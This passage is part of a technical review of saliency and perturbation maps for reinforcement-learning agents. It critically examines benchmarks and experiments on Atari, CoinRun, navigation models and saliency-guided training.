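Huber and colleagues provided the first computational benchmark of perturbation maps for agents. They trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods. Two were the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which they call Noise Sensitivity, and SARFA. The other three came from image classification:

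- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the frame and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the Q-value that each one leaves.
- LIME divides the frame into segments, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the segments present.

They did not test gradient maps, so the benchmark ranks perturbation methods against one another only.

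Huber and colleagues ran Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test on 1,000 states per game. Most of the methods depended clearly on the learned weights, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was random. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues altered one part of the blur method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions greatly increased the dependence on the weights.

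A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer and W the output weights. If W consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², then for n actions the average score is

E[½‖WΔh‖²] = ½ n s² ‖Δh‖²

The score then measures how much the hidden layer changes, and a random output layer produces nearly the same map as any other with similarly spread weights. This is a serious weakness in a map meant to explain a choice, because the output layer turns features into actions. A gradient map of a single logit does not sum squares over actions, so it should not have this weakness, but the comparison did not include a test of this.

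In their uncovering test, which reveals 84 pixels at a time, a larger area under the recovery curve means a more faithful map. They started from black frames and from random noise, and measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which they computed by subtracting the mean Q-value over the actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, the average areas were:

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
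|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity (blur) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the map and the test used suitable perturbations. With black patches, occlusion did much better than a random ranking on black frames but worse on noisy ones. Grey patches reversed this. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random ranking beat all the original methods when the test measured the advantage on noisy frames. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. The standard deviations are often as large as the averages, so small differences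 in the table mean little.

A perturbation map records how the network responds to one kind of change to its input. This can be the right thing to measure, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where painting an object black deletes it, so SARFA with black circles measures which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score, while the other methods regularly did. This fits the rules of the game, since the score is informative about the value of a state but irrelevant to where to go next. But no method in the benchmark identified the most important region in general.

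The benchmark may also overstate how well the methods perform. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by their results in the same kind of uncovering test, using ten states of Ms. Pac-Man. However, they excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map, and some of those had done much better. Occlusion with single-pixel patches scored 6.76 in the selection test, compared with 2.33 for the two-pixel patches they used, but it took 11 seconds per map. At that rate, mapping a minute of play with 900 decisions would take almost three hours.

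The blur method did not do well, although it is often presented as the improvement on gradients. On black frames it beat the random ranking in all four games, usually by a small margin, but on noisy frames it lost five of eight comparisons. Adding the gradient of the chosen action's advantage to this test would be straightforward and would address the question directly. Huber and colleagues found their randomisation results similar to published ones for gradients, but those came from image classifiers, so both the networks and the images differ.

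### Integrated gradients and interventions in navigation models

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies both a gradient-based method and direct interventions to four policies: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. These networks follow written directions through a building, such as "go down the hall". They combine the instruction with current and past camera images and choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. They are built on large pretrained models for images and text, so they are far bigger and deeper than an Atari policy.

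For the gradient-based method, the group used integrated gradients along a path from a corrupted observation to the real one. The output was the average log-probability of the tokens that encode the chosen actions, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. For the interventions, the group used the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues developed for robot arms in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026). ISS blurs many random combinations of regions, measures how much each blur changes the action, and scores each region by the average change over the blurs that included it.

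Zhang and colleagues use the squared change in the action, which is better justified than the squared change in logits that Greydanus and colleagues use. If a policy outputs the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, the squared distance between two means is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. This argument does not apply to a softmax policy, because logits are not means. Makowski and colleagues adapted the score to navigation by measuring how far the predicted path moved and turned.

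They collected 200 decision points and marked by hand the parts of each image that mattered for the next move. They then computed the share of each map's highest-ranked pixels that fell inside the marked area:

| Model | Top 1%: ISS | Top 1%: integrated gradients | Top 10%: ISS | Top 10%: integrated gradients | Top 50%: ISS | Top 50%: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
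| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

ISS and integrated gradients differ most in their brightest pixels. For three of the models, the top 1% of the ISS map fell in the marked area noticeably more often. Over the brightest half of the pixels, the two methods are nearly equal, and for NaVILA, integrated gradients scored higher from the top 10% onwards. Makowski and colleagues conclude that ISS agrees better with the annotations. They suggest that the gradient may fade over the long path back through the network, which would make the maps diffuse. Their conclusion is plausible for the brightest pixels, but the figures do not support a general advantage for ISS.

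These figures also don't show which method is more faithful, because the maps are scored against a person's judgement of what should matter. A map that correctly showed the policy relying on an irrelevant wall would score lower. The two methods measure different outputs as well. If a blur makes "forward" less likely but still the first choice, the log-probability falls while the predicted path stays the same, so ISS is zero. When the group deleted words from the instructions, 48% of the samples for AwareVLN had an ISS of exactly zero. A direct comparison would blur the regions that each map ranks highest and measure the same output for both.

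Both methods placed many of their highest values outside the marked areas. Makowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond about as strongly to things a person would consider irrelevant as to relevant ones. The agreement between two methods with different weaknesses makes this interpretation more credible, though errors in the maps or the annotations could also contribute to the result.

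Another test blurred the past images that the models keep in memory. This changed CorrectNav's individual actions substantially and AwareVLN's less, but AwareVLN's success rate over full runs fell further. With 90% of the memory blurred, it dropped from 58% to 16%, while CorrectNav's dropped from 56% to 36%. CorrectNav could apparently recover from altered decisions by using the instruction and the current view. The effect of an input on one action, even when measured accurately, is therefore a poor guide to how much that input matters over a whole run.

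## Interventions on the game state and the network

Blurring or erasing part of a frame produces an unrealistic image. Researchers can avoid this by changing the game state, for example by moving an enemy, and letting the game draw the new frame. They can also leave the frame unchanged and edit the network's weights. They have used both approaches to test what saliency maps seem to show, but only a small part of this work concerns gradients with respect to pixels.

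### Changing the game before it draws the frame

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Atrey, Clary and Jensen start from a causal diagram. In the diagram, a drawing function F turns the game state, which includes the positions of the objects and the score, into pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action. The agent's behaviour is a sequence of these steps.

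To make a perturbation map, the experimenter changes the pixels directly, without changing the game state. If the experimenter blurs the ball, the state still contains an ordinary ball, so the frame no longer matches the state. If the experimenter moves the ball in the state instead, the rendering function F draws a sharp ball in its new place. The game could draw this frame, though it might never reach that state in normal play. F also almost never produces the single-pixel changes that a gradient map describes.

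Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change. A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the state. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the wall in Breakout so that it still has a gap. A *fat-hand* intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters, such as teleporting the agent to a new position. Which label applies depends on the concept. For example, moving the gap preserves "there is a gap" but changes "the gap is above the paddle".

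The group changed the game state using Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games with adjustable settings. They phrased each hypothesis in the three-part form described earlier, which links salient objects to a learned representation and a behaviour. The trained weights are fixed, so they argue that if an object is bright because the agent has learned to recognise it, it should stay about as bright when the state around it changes. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box centred on it.

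All the agents used one algorithm, A2C, with the DQN's convolutional network, and trained for 40 million iterations. The group chose its hypotheses by watching episodes and noting patterns in the maps that looked atypical or interesting, or that other researchers had often described.

### Moved bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the upper rows, and people often describe agents as aiming for tunnels. A perturbation map of one frame was bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks in that frame, and separately mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlight did not keep its pattern and strength at the mirrored tunnel in either case.

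They also slid the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when the bricks moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the result was still asymmetric. They concluded that the tunnel's saliency depends heavily on its location, so a bright tunnel is not evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

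Of the three studies, this one has the weakest measurements. The shifts start from a single original frame, and the paper gives no sample size. Under the hypothesis, the agent should also move the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel, but the study measured only saliency. Counting how often the ball enters a tunnel on the left and on the right would test this behaviour directly. The appendix has gradient results for the other two studies but none for Breakout.

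### An altered score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player traverses a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. That would be possible in a deterministic game, where the same score could always go with the same position on the board. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

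- *Intermittent reset* set the score to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- *Random varying* replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- *Fixed* kept it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- *Decremented* started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps of an episode. Every change altered the accumulated reward, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The main text covers maps that mask whole objects, and the appendix adds perturbation maps and gradient maps:

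| Change to the score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random varying | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decremented | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

For gradient maps, the change in saliency accounts for only 2% to 8% of the variance in the change in reward. All four of these correlations have p-values below 0.00001, but those values are what one gets by treating the 1,000 time steps as independent, and neighbouring steps in a game are far from independent. The treatment of dead agents also matters. After a death, the group set the saliency to zero and kept the reward at its last value, which could make the two differences move together even if the map contained no information about behaviour. (The main text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention,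 whereas the table has three of the four below 0.001, so the wording is probably a slip.)

Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that saliency maps are not enough to determine how the agent behaves, since similar maps accompanied quite different rewards. But the maps did identify an input that mattered. They marked the score, which a person might have dismissed as irrelevant to steering, and changing the score harmed the agent's performance. The maps did not show how much damage a particular change would do, because gradients describe only the effects of slight changes.

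The evidence would be stronger with a control that changed something equally large but dark in the saliency map. If that left the reward unchanged, the score's brightness in the map would have had predictive value. Without this control, the result could also mean that the agent fails whenever anything on the screen looks unfamiliar. A score that counts down from 3,000 is certainly unfamiliar, even though the game can draw every digit of it.

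### Enemy distance in Amidar

The third hypothesis was that enemies near the player are salient because the agent has learned to notice and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the saliency of five enemies and their distances from the player over 1,000 frames of one episode. They then intervened at each time step by moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that enemies are more salient when they are near.

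| Map | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five enemies |

In the object maps in the main text, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness is mixed in ordinary play and close to zero after the intervention. The listed correlation of −0.298 cannot have a p-value of 0.35 with 1,000 frames, so it is probably a misprint for −0.030. The group reports that the other two maps show no correlation either, but this does not fit the tables. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when near in the perturbation maps, with tiny p-values. The gradient maps showed the same tendency much more weakly, reaching p < 0.05 for four of the five enemies.

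That correlation could still come from something other than distance, for example if enemies come close mostly in parts of the board where the map is bright anyway. The intervention was meant to settle this, but it was small. The paper doesn't give its sample sizes, though the published correlations and p-values imply roughly 100 to 150 measurements for most enemies. With 130 measurements, the test would miss a true correlation of −0.1, about the size found for gradient maps in ordinary play, about 80% of the time.

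The gradient results after the intervention are stranger, because the appendix gives a slope, correlation and p-value of 0 for all five enemies. Atrey and colleagues describe the gradient maps as performing worst here and infer that distance has no effect on them. But a regression on noisy measurements almost never produces a slope of exactly 0, let alone five times. A p-value of 0 would also be overwhelming evidence of a relationship, which contradicts a slope of 0.

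The slope would be exactly 0 if the measured saliency were the same in every altered frame. That could happen if the enemy's pixels all had zero gradient, or if scaling and rounding had turned small values into zeros. Zero gradient throughout the box in every frame seems unlikely, because the same enemies had varying saliency in ordinary play. It is also possible that nothing was measured. The group moved only salient enemies, so if no enemy in the gradient maps passed the saliency threshold, the table might contain zeros as placeholders, which would also explain the p-values. These are guesses, but the published code should make it possible to check them. Until someone does, it is better to treat the zeros as missing data than as evidence that gradient saliency doesn't depend on distance.

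### Does a sound map have to follow the object?

The argument from the Breakout study assumes that a good map should stay nearly the same, apart from moving along, when someone mirrors or shifts the scene. That would be true if the policy treated the two scenes alike. The two-pixel policy shows what happens if it does not. Swapping the pixels turns the observation (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), and the Jacobian changes from

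[[2, 0], [0, 0]] to [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

After the swap, the first pixel is still bright in the left logit's map, and the second pixel is now bright in the right logit's map, which was blank before. If the maps had followed the swap, the left logit's map would now be blank and the right logit's map would have a 2 at the second pixel. The derivatives are exact at both observations. The policy itself is asymmetric, going left with probability 0.5 before the swap and 0.97 after it, so a map that stayed symmetric would be wrong.

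The architecture of an Atari policy does not make it symmetric under reflection. Its convolutional filters can respond differently to a mirrored ball, and its fully connected layer has separate weights for each location. The policy may not learn the symmetry in training either if tunnels usually open on the same side. So if the highlight does not follow the tunnel after a reflection, the saliency map may be unfaithful, or it may be a faithful map of an agent that handles the two sides differently. In the second case, the experiment refutes the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel.

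A method can also pass the invariance test without being faithful. An edge detector, which ignores the policy, would outline the tunnel wherever it went. The test therefore also needs to compare the policy's action probabilities in the original and mirrored scenes, with "left" and "right" exchanged in the mirrored one. If the policy behaves the same way in both but the map is not mirrored with the scene, that is evidence against the map as a guide to behaviour. Even then, a gradient map might be correct, because two scenes can produce equal probabilities but different gradients.

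Later work suggests that agents often lack the invariances people expect. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents trained with several algorithms on 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions of them. Most of the changes, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, made the game easier or left its difficulty the same. Every kind of agent performed significantly worse over the full set of changes. In a study with 128 people on 15 games, the players adapted far better than the agents.

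Blüml and colleagues also describe misleading importance maps from Pong agents trained with PPO. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball's vertical position, so an agent can use the paddle to estimate where the ball is. The agents did worse when experimenters hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. In one version, the opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent, which should not affect a player who is watching the ball.

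This confirms that the agents depend on the opponent's paddle, though it does not show that they ignore the ball. The map correctly highlighted the paddle. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the ball to locate the ball and the paddle for some other purpose, and no map that scores pixels separately could have corrected that assumption. This is good evidence for Atrey and colleagues' view that saliency maps are *exploratory* (useful for suggesting hypotheses) rather than *explanatory*. Blüml and colleagues did not measure how often maps mislead, because they tested the behaviour of many agents but did not systematically compare it with maps.

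The general conclusion therefore has support beyond two games and one algorithm, but the added evidence is mostly about agents' behaviour. The direct evidence about gradient maps still comes from the appendix on Amidar, where one of the two experiments produced the suspicious zeros. All of the evidence concerns agents without memory. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work poorly on recurrent agents, which could remember the earlier frames.

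Extending the tests to more games has become much easier. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to alter a running game by overwriting values in its memory, such as the colour or position of an object. By 2025, the collection had more than 224 variations across 33 games, including one that moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games in code that runs on a graphics processor. Researchers can use it to replace a rule, for instance by switching off the monkeys in Kangaroo, and to run thousands of altered copies at once. A natural next experiment would be to compute gradient maps and action probabilities before and after each of these changes.

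### Editing the network to test a map

Editing the network avoids unfamiliar frames. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the network of an agent that plays CoinRun to check their interpretation of it. The agent runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the end. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion time steps, and it failed about one level in 200.

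"Understanding RL Vision" applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of to the pixels. This layer has 32 channels, each with one number at every position. The baseline was all zeros, and the output was the value estimate, which is the agent's estimate of its chance of success. A positive attribution marks something that raises this estimate, and a negative one marks something that lowers it.

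Thirty-two channels are hard to interpret, so Hilton and colleagues reduced them to a small number of directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many patterns as sums of a few. They named each direction by looking at the screen patches that activated it most strongly. One seemed to detect buzzsaws, another coins and another enemies moving left. Like most of the interpretations of agents described earlier, these names came from visual inspection, but the group then tested two of them.

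Let h be the layer's output at one position and v the direction that seems to detect buzzsaws. The edit removes v from the input to the next layer:

h_new = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

The group built this subtraction into the next layer's weights. Because v was concentrated almost entirely in one channel, the effect was close to disconnecting that channel. If the name was right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

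| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised buzzsaw failures about 34-fold but did not raise other failures. Removing the enemy direction did not change buzzsaw failures and mainly raised failures involving enemies that moved left. Failures involving enemies moving right also increased, which may be because some of those enemies had turned around. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because if damage to any channel made the agent generally clumsy, both edits would have produced a similar pattern of failures.

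However, the interpretation was incomplete, because the network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not reveal. When the group made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness. Repeated editing raised this to at most around 50% before harming the agent's other abilities.

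Unlike a pixel gradient, this method can separate features that occupy the same pixels. An enemy moving left and one moving right may be equally bright on a pixel map, but they activate different directions in the network. The edit also tested a prediction about behaviour over whole levels that could easily have failed. The survey of 46 claims showed that very few claims based on pixel gradients have been tested this way.

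But the edit tests whether a feature is labelled correctly and whether it matters, not whether the attributions for a particular frame are right. The group attributed the value estimate, while the failures depend on the actions, and they could perhaps have found the same channel without integrated gradients. They also report some odd attributions, with the buzzsaw feature sometimes having positive and negative values at neighbouring positions. They suspect that correlated features cause this. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should together raise the value by 2%, the network could learn +1% for each, or +3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. In the second case, the wall would appear to lower the value, although the network's estimate is correct.

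For the same reason, positive attribution on a coin does not show that the agent is trying to reach it. The coin is always at the end of these levels, so the value could rise because a coin means the end is near. Moving the coin to the middle of a level would distinguish the two explanations, as moving the tunnel did in Breakout.

The network was also unusually easy to interpret. Hilton and colleagues used fewer convolutional layers than the design they started from, removed the connections that bypass layers, and chose a form of pooling that gives smoother gradients without a grid pattern. Training on varied levels also seems to have helped. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective and not completely blind, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between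 variety and interpretability highly unproven. If it holds, agents trained on Breakout or Amidar, which repeat the same layout, may be among the hardest to explain in terms of objects.

Gradients with respect to the pixels were less helpful in this network. The group tried to synthesise images that activate individual channels, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for the classes of an image classifier, but beyond the first layer they got only featureless clouds of colour. They think the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which works on CoinRun screens but makes the network respond unpredictably to other images. This fits the conjecture that part of the noise in a policy's gradient map comes from pixel changes that never occur in the game. The support is indirect, because synthesis moves an image many steps away from real screens, while a gradient map is computed at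 a real screen.

### A differentiable game console

In all these experiments, nobody knows independently how the network reaches its decision. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) instead uses a complex system whose workings are completely known, the Atari 2600 console. Maier, Bayer and Krauss rebuilt the console in software in two programming languages, so that one can differentiate the picture with respect to the joystick, the memory and the game program. On all 64 games tested, both versions produced exactly the same memory contents and pixels as an established emulator.

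A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, whose derivatives are mostly zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues therefore run each step normally but use a smooth substitute in the backward pass. At a branch in the program, for example, the substitute for a yes-or-no condition is a gate

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

where z measures how clearly the condition holds and α sets how sharp the gate is. They join the two versions with a *straight-through estimator*:

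output = soft + stop(hard − soft)

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The soft terms therefore cancel in the forward pass, leaving exactly the hard value, and only the soft term contributes to the gradient in the backward pass. The result is a *surrogate gradient*, the derivative of a substitute function rather than of the console.

A demonstration in Space Invaders differentiated the screen with respect to the joystick. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels, so the ordinary derivative is zero everywhere. A saliency map based on this derivative would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen. Replacing the position with a smooth one for the backward pass put the entire gradient on the cannon. The reverse calculation, which finds the joystick input that would move the cannon to the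 right, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

The first half of the demonstration is an extreme case of saturation, with the correct answer known from the console's wiring. The second half is less impressive than it sounds, because the group inserted the smooth position at the cannon, so the gradient could hardly have appeared anywhere else. The size of a surrogate gradient also depends on arbitrary settings. At z = 0.25, the derivative of the gate is about 0.47 for α = 2, 0.89 for α = 6 and 0.13 for α = 20, although the console computes the same thing each time. The known wiring can therefore confirm a gradient's location and sign, but not its magnitude.

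Maier and colleagues are explicit that they have not ranked attribution methods or studied a trained agent. A policy connected to the console would still be a network with unknown workings. What the console could add is the missing link between pixels and game state. For a game variable s, such as the ball's horizontal position, the chain rule gives

∂z_a/∂s = Σ_i (∂z_a/∂x_i)(∂x_i/∂s)

The first factor is the policy's ordinary gradient map, and the second describes how the screen changes with s. Their product measures how the logit responds to moving the ball rather than to brightening a single pixel. One can already approximate this product by moving the ball one pixel in an altered game and multiplying the difference between the two frames by the gradient map. Comparing that estimate with the actual change in the logit would show how well the gradient predicts the policy's response to changes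 that can occur in the game.

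## Experiments that change the policy and measure its gradients

A noisy gradient map may accurately show that the network's gradients are noisy. In that case, getting a cleaner map requires changing the network, either by training the policy differently or by altering its calculations while it runs. Researchers have tried both, and the published maps look cleaner afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the cleaner maps explain the policy's decisions better, especially when a method trains the gradients to look clean.

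### Training a student with clean gradients

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, wanted gradient maps that resemble blur-based perturbation maps. They used policy distillation, training a new network (the student) to imitate a finished policy (the teacher), and added a penalty on the student's gradients. They named the combination DIGR.

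The experiments used three tasks. In Red-Fetch-Green, a red agent in a small grid room must pick up a green object and leave a yellow and a blue one alone. The other two tasks were Breakout and driving on a highway in the simulator CARLA. The teachers, trained with PPO, always succeeded in Red-Fetch-Green, averaged 320 points in Breakout, and learned to steer around other cars in CARLA.

For each stored screen x, Xing and colleagues blurred the area around each pixel i and measured how far the teacher's action probabilities moved:

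P_i = KL(π_teacher(x) ‖ π_teacher(x blurred around i))

The student's gradient map is

G_i = |Σ_a π_a ∂π_a/∂x_i|

They divided each map by its own largest value and trained the student to minimise

(1/N) Σ_i 1[P_i ≤ 0.1] · G_i + α · KL(π_teacher(x) ‖ π_student(x))

The first term penalises the student's gradient only at pixels where blurring hardly affected the teacher. The second keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's. The weight α was 0.01 for Red-Fetch-Green and Breakout and 1 for driving. Because perturbation maps are slow to compute, the group made them in advance for 1,000 screens from Red-Fetch-Green, 10,000 from Breakout and 2,500 from driving.

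The quantity in G_i is the gradient of ½Σ_a π_a², a sum that is largest when the policy is certain of one action and smallest when all actions are equally likely. A pixel is therefore bright in the map when changing it would make the policy more or less certain, whichever action it favours. In the two-pixel policy, where both probabilities are 0.5, brightening the first pixel raises one probability and lowers the other at the same rate, so the terms cancel and the map is blank. The gradient of the logit difference at that pixel, however, is 2. One advantage of G_i is that it uses probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it.

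Xing and colleagues scored the maps on 10,000 screens of Red-Fetch-Green. They counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty black tiles as unimportant, and left out the walls and the other two objects. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel is brighter in the map than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

| Map | Policy | Total on important pixels | Total on unimportant pixels | AUC |
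|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Teacher | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients | Teacher | 67.79 | 232.09 | 0.900 |
| Guided backpropagation | Teacher | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Blur perturbation | Teacher | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| SARFA | Teacher | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |
| Gradient | DIGR student | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The student's gradient map is far cleaner than the teacher's, but the test is easy. Any method that highlights objects and leaves plain black areas dark will score well, including guided backpropagation, which reached 0.993 without retraining. The test also leaves out the yellow and blue objects, which removes the more interesting comparison between the object the agent should fetch and the ones it should ignore.

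The student's map is also fast to compute. In the driving task, a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map 0.0021 seconds on the same graphics card. A new camera image arrives every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 images arrive while the card computes one blur map.

Xing and colleagues report reward and robustness as curves rather than final figures. The students' rewards came close to the teachers' in all three tasks. Under four kinds of adversarial attack, in Red-Fetch-Green and driving, the students were much more robust than the teachers. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly more robust, so most of the gain came from the gradient penalty. But all four attacks use gradients to find a damaging change to the screen, and training a network to have small gradients may simply make such changes harder to find. An attack that does not use gradients, or one computed on the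 teacher and applied to the student, would show how much of the robustness is real.

### A clean map of a different policy

The student's gradients agree with the teacher's perturbation map because the loss penalized large gradients where that map is dark. The agreement is therefore evidence that the training worked, but not that either map is faithful. If blurring fails to reveal something the teacher relies on, the student learns to have a small gradient there too.

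Blurring can't reveal reliance on a plain black area, because it leaves the area unchanged. Yet an empty tile can matter, since an object appearing on it might change the best move. Suppose that a pixel x is 0 on an empty tile and 1 on an object, and that the teacher's logit contains the term x. The student could learn

2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

instead. Both terms are 0 on an empty tile and 1 on an object, so the two policies act identically on every screen the game can draw. On an empty tile, however, the teacher's derivative is 1 and the student's is 0. The penalty would favour the student's version, which puts the empty tile on a flat part of the function. In that case the map has become cleaner through saturation.

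The student in this example ignores faint changes to an empty tile, so its map is correct, and ignoring faint noise is useful. But the map would be a worse guide to how the student responds when an object appears there. Xing and colleagues do not test whether their students learned functions of this kind. Brightening an empty tile in small steps and recording the logits could test this.

The student's saliency map, like that of any retrained network, doesn't explain the original policy. Distillation makes the student's action probabilities similar to the teacher's on the training screens but doesn't constrain their gradients to match, so the student may use different features to choose the same action.

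A less circular test would compare the student's gradients with the student's own perturbation map, which Xing and colleagues define but do not use in their evaluation. A test with planted cues, like the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues, would be better still. If the teacher relied on a hint and the student learned to rely on it too, a useful gradient map should show that reliance.

### Using the map as a mask

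*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) used saliency maps to make agents play better on unfamiliar screens. Its method, SGQN, penalises the agent if its Q-value changes when only the highlighted pixels remain. Unlike DIGR's gradient penalty, this tests the map against a large change in the input.

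The agents controlled simulated bodies, for example a walking figure or a cart balancing a pole. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which one part of the network estimates Q-values and another chooses continuous actions. At each update, Bertoin and colleagues made a map of the Q-value with guided backpropagation and turned it into a mask M. The mask kept the highest 5% of values, or 2% in the two tasks with smaller objects, and set everything else to zero. They then added a consistency loss to the usual training of the Q-values:

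L_C = (Q(x, a) − Q(M ⊙ x, a))²

A second loss trained the network to reconstruct the original screen's mask, using an extra output branch, from a blend of the screen and a random photograph. The network can do this only if its internal features still encode where the important pixels are.

They trained every agent for 500,000 steps on a fixed background and tested it with videos in the background. In the harder version, the video replaced the ground and shadows too. The average rewards over five tasks were:

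| Agent | Original background | Video background | Video also replaces ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the hardest test, SGQN scored about twice as high as SAC with either of SGQN's two extra losses alone. The best competing method, SVEA, averaged 468 in that test. SVEA and another competitor, SODA, each contain a loss resembling one of SGQN's but do not use saliency maps. When Bertoin and colleagues combined SVEA and SODA, the combination averaged only 401, so having two extra losses does not explain SGQN's advantage.

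The results show less clearly whether the mask has to come from the policy's own gradient. Mask prediction alone did slightly worse than SODA, which uses a different prediction target and scored 836 and 430 in the two video tests. Guided backpropagation also tends to outline objects, and the object in these tasks is usually the body the agent controls. A mask from an edge filter or a motion detector would therefore be a useful control, since it might have worked nearly as well.

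SGQN also generalised well in some robot tests but not all. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a marked spot, SGQN averaged 24.9 across three unfamiliar settings, compared with 31.8 in training and −6.1 for the next-best method. When the robot had to insert a peg into a box, SGQN had the best average but scored −72.0 in one setting, the worst score of the four methods compared.

Bertoin and colleagues show examples in which the highlighted pixels lie on the controlled body for SGQN and partly on the background for other agents, but they don't measure how often this happens. The pictures show binary masks, which contain the same number of bright pixels for every agent at a given threshold, so they can show that the brightest pixels have moved but not whether the rest of the gradient has become less noisy.

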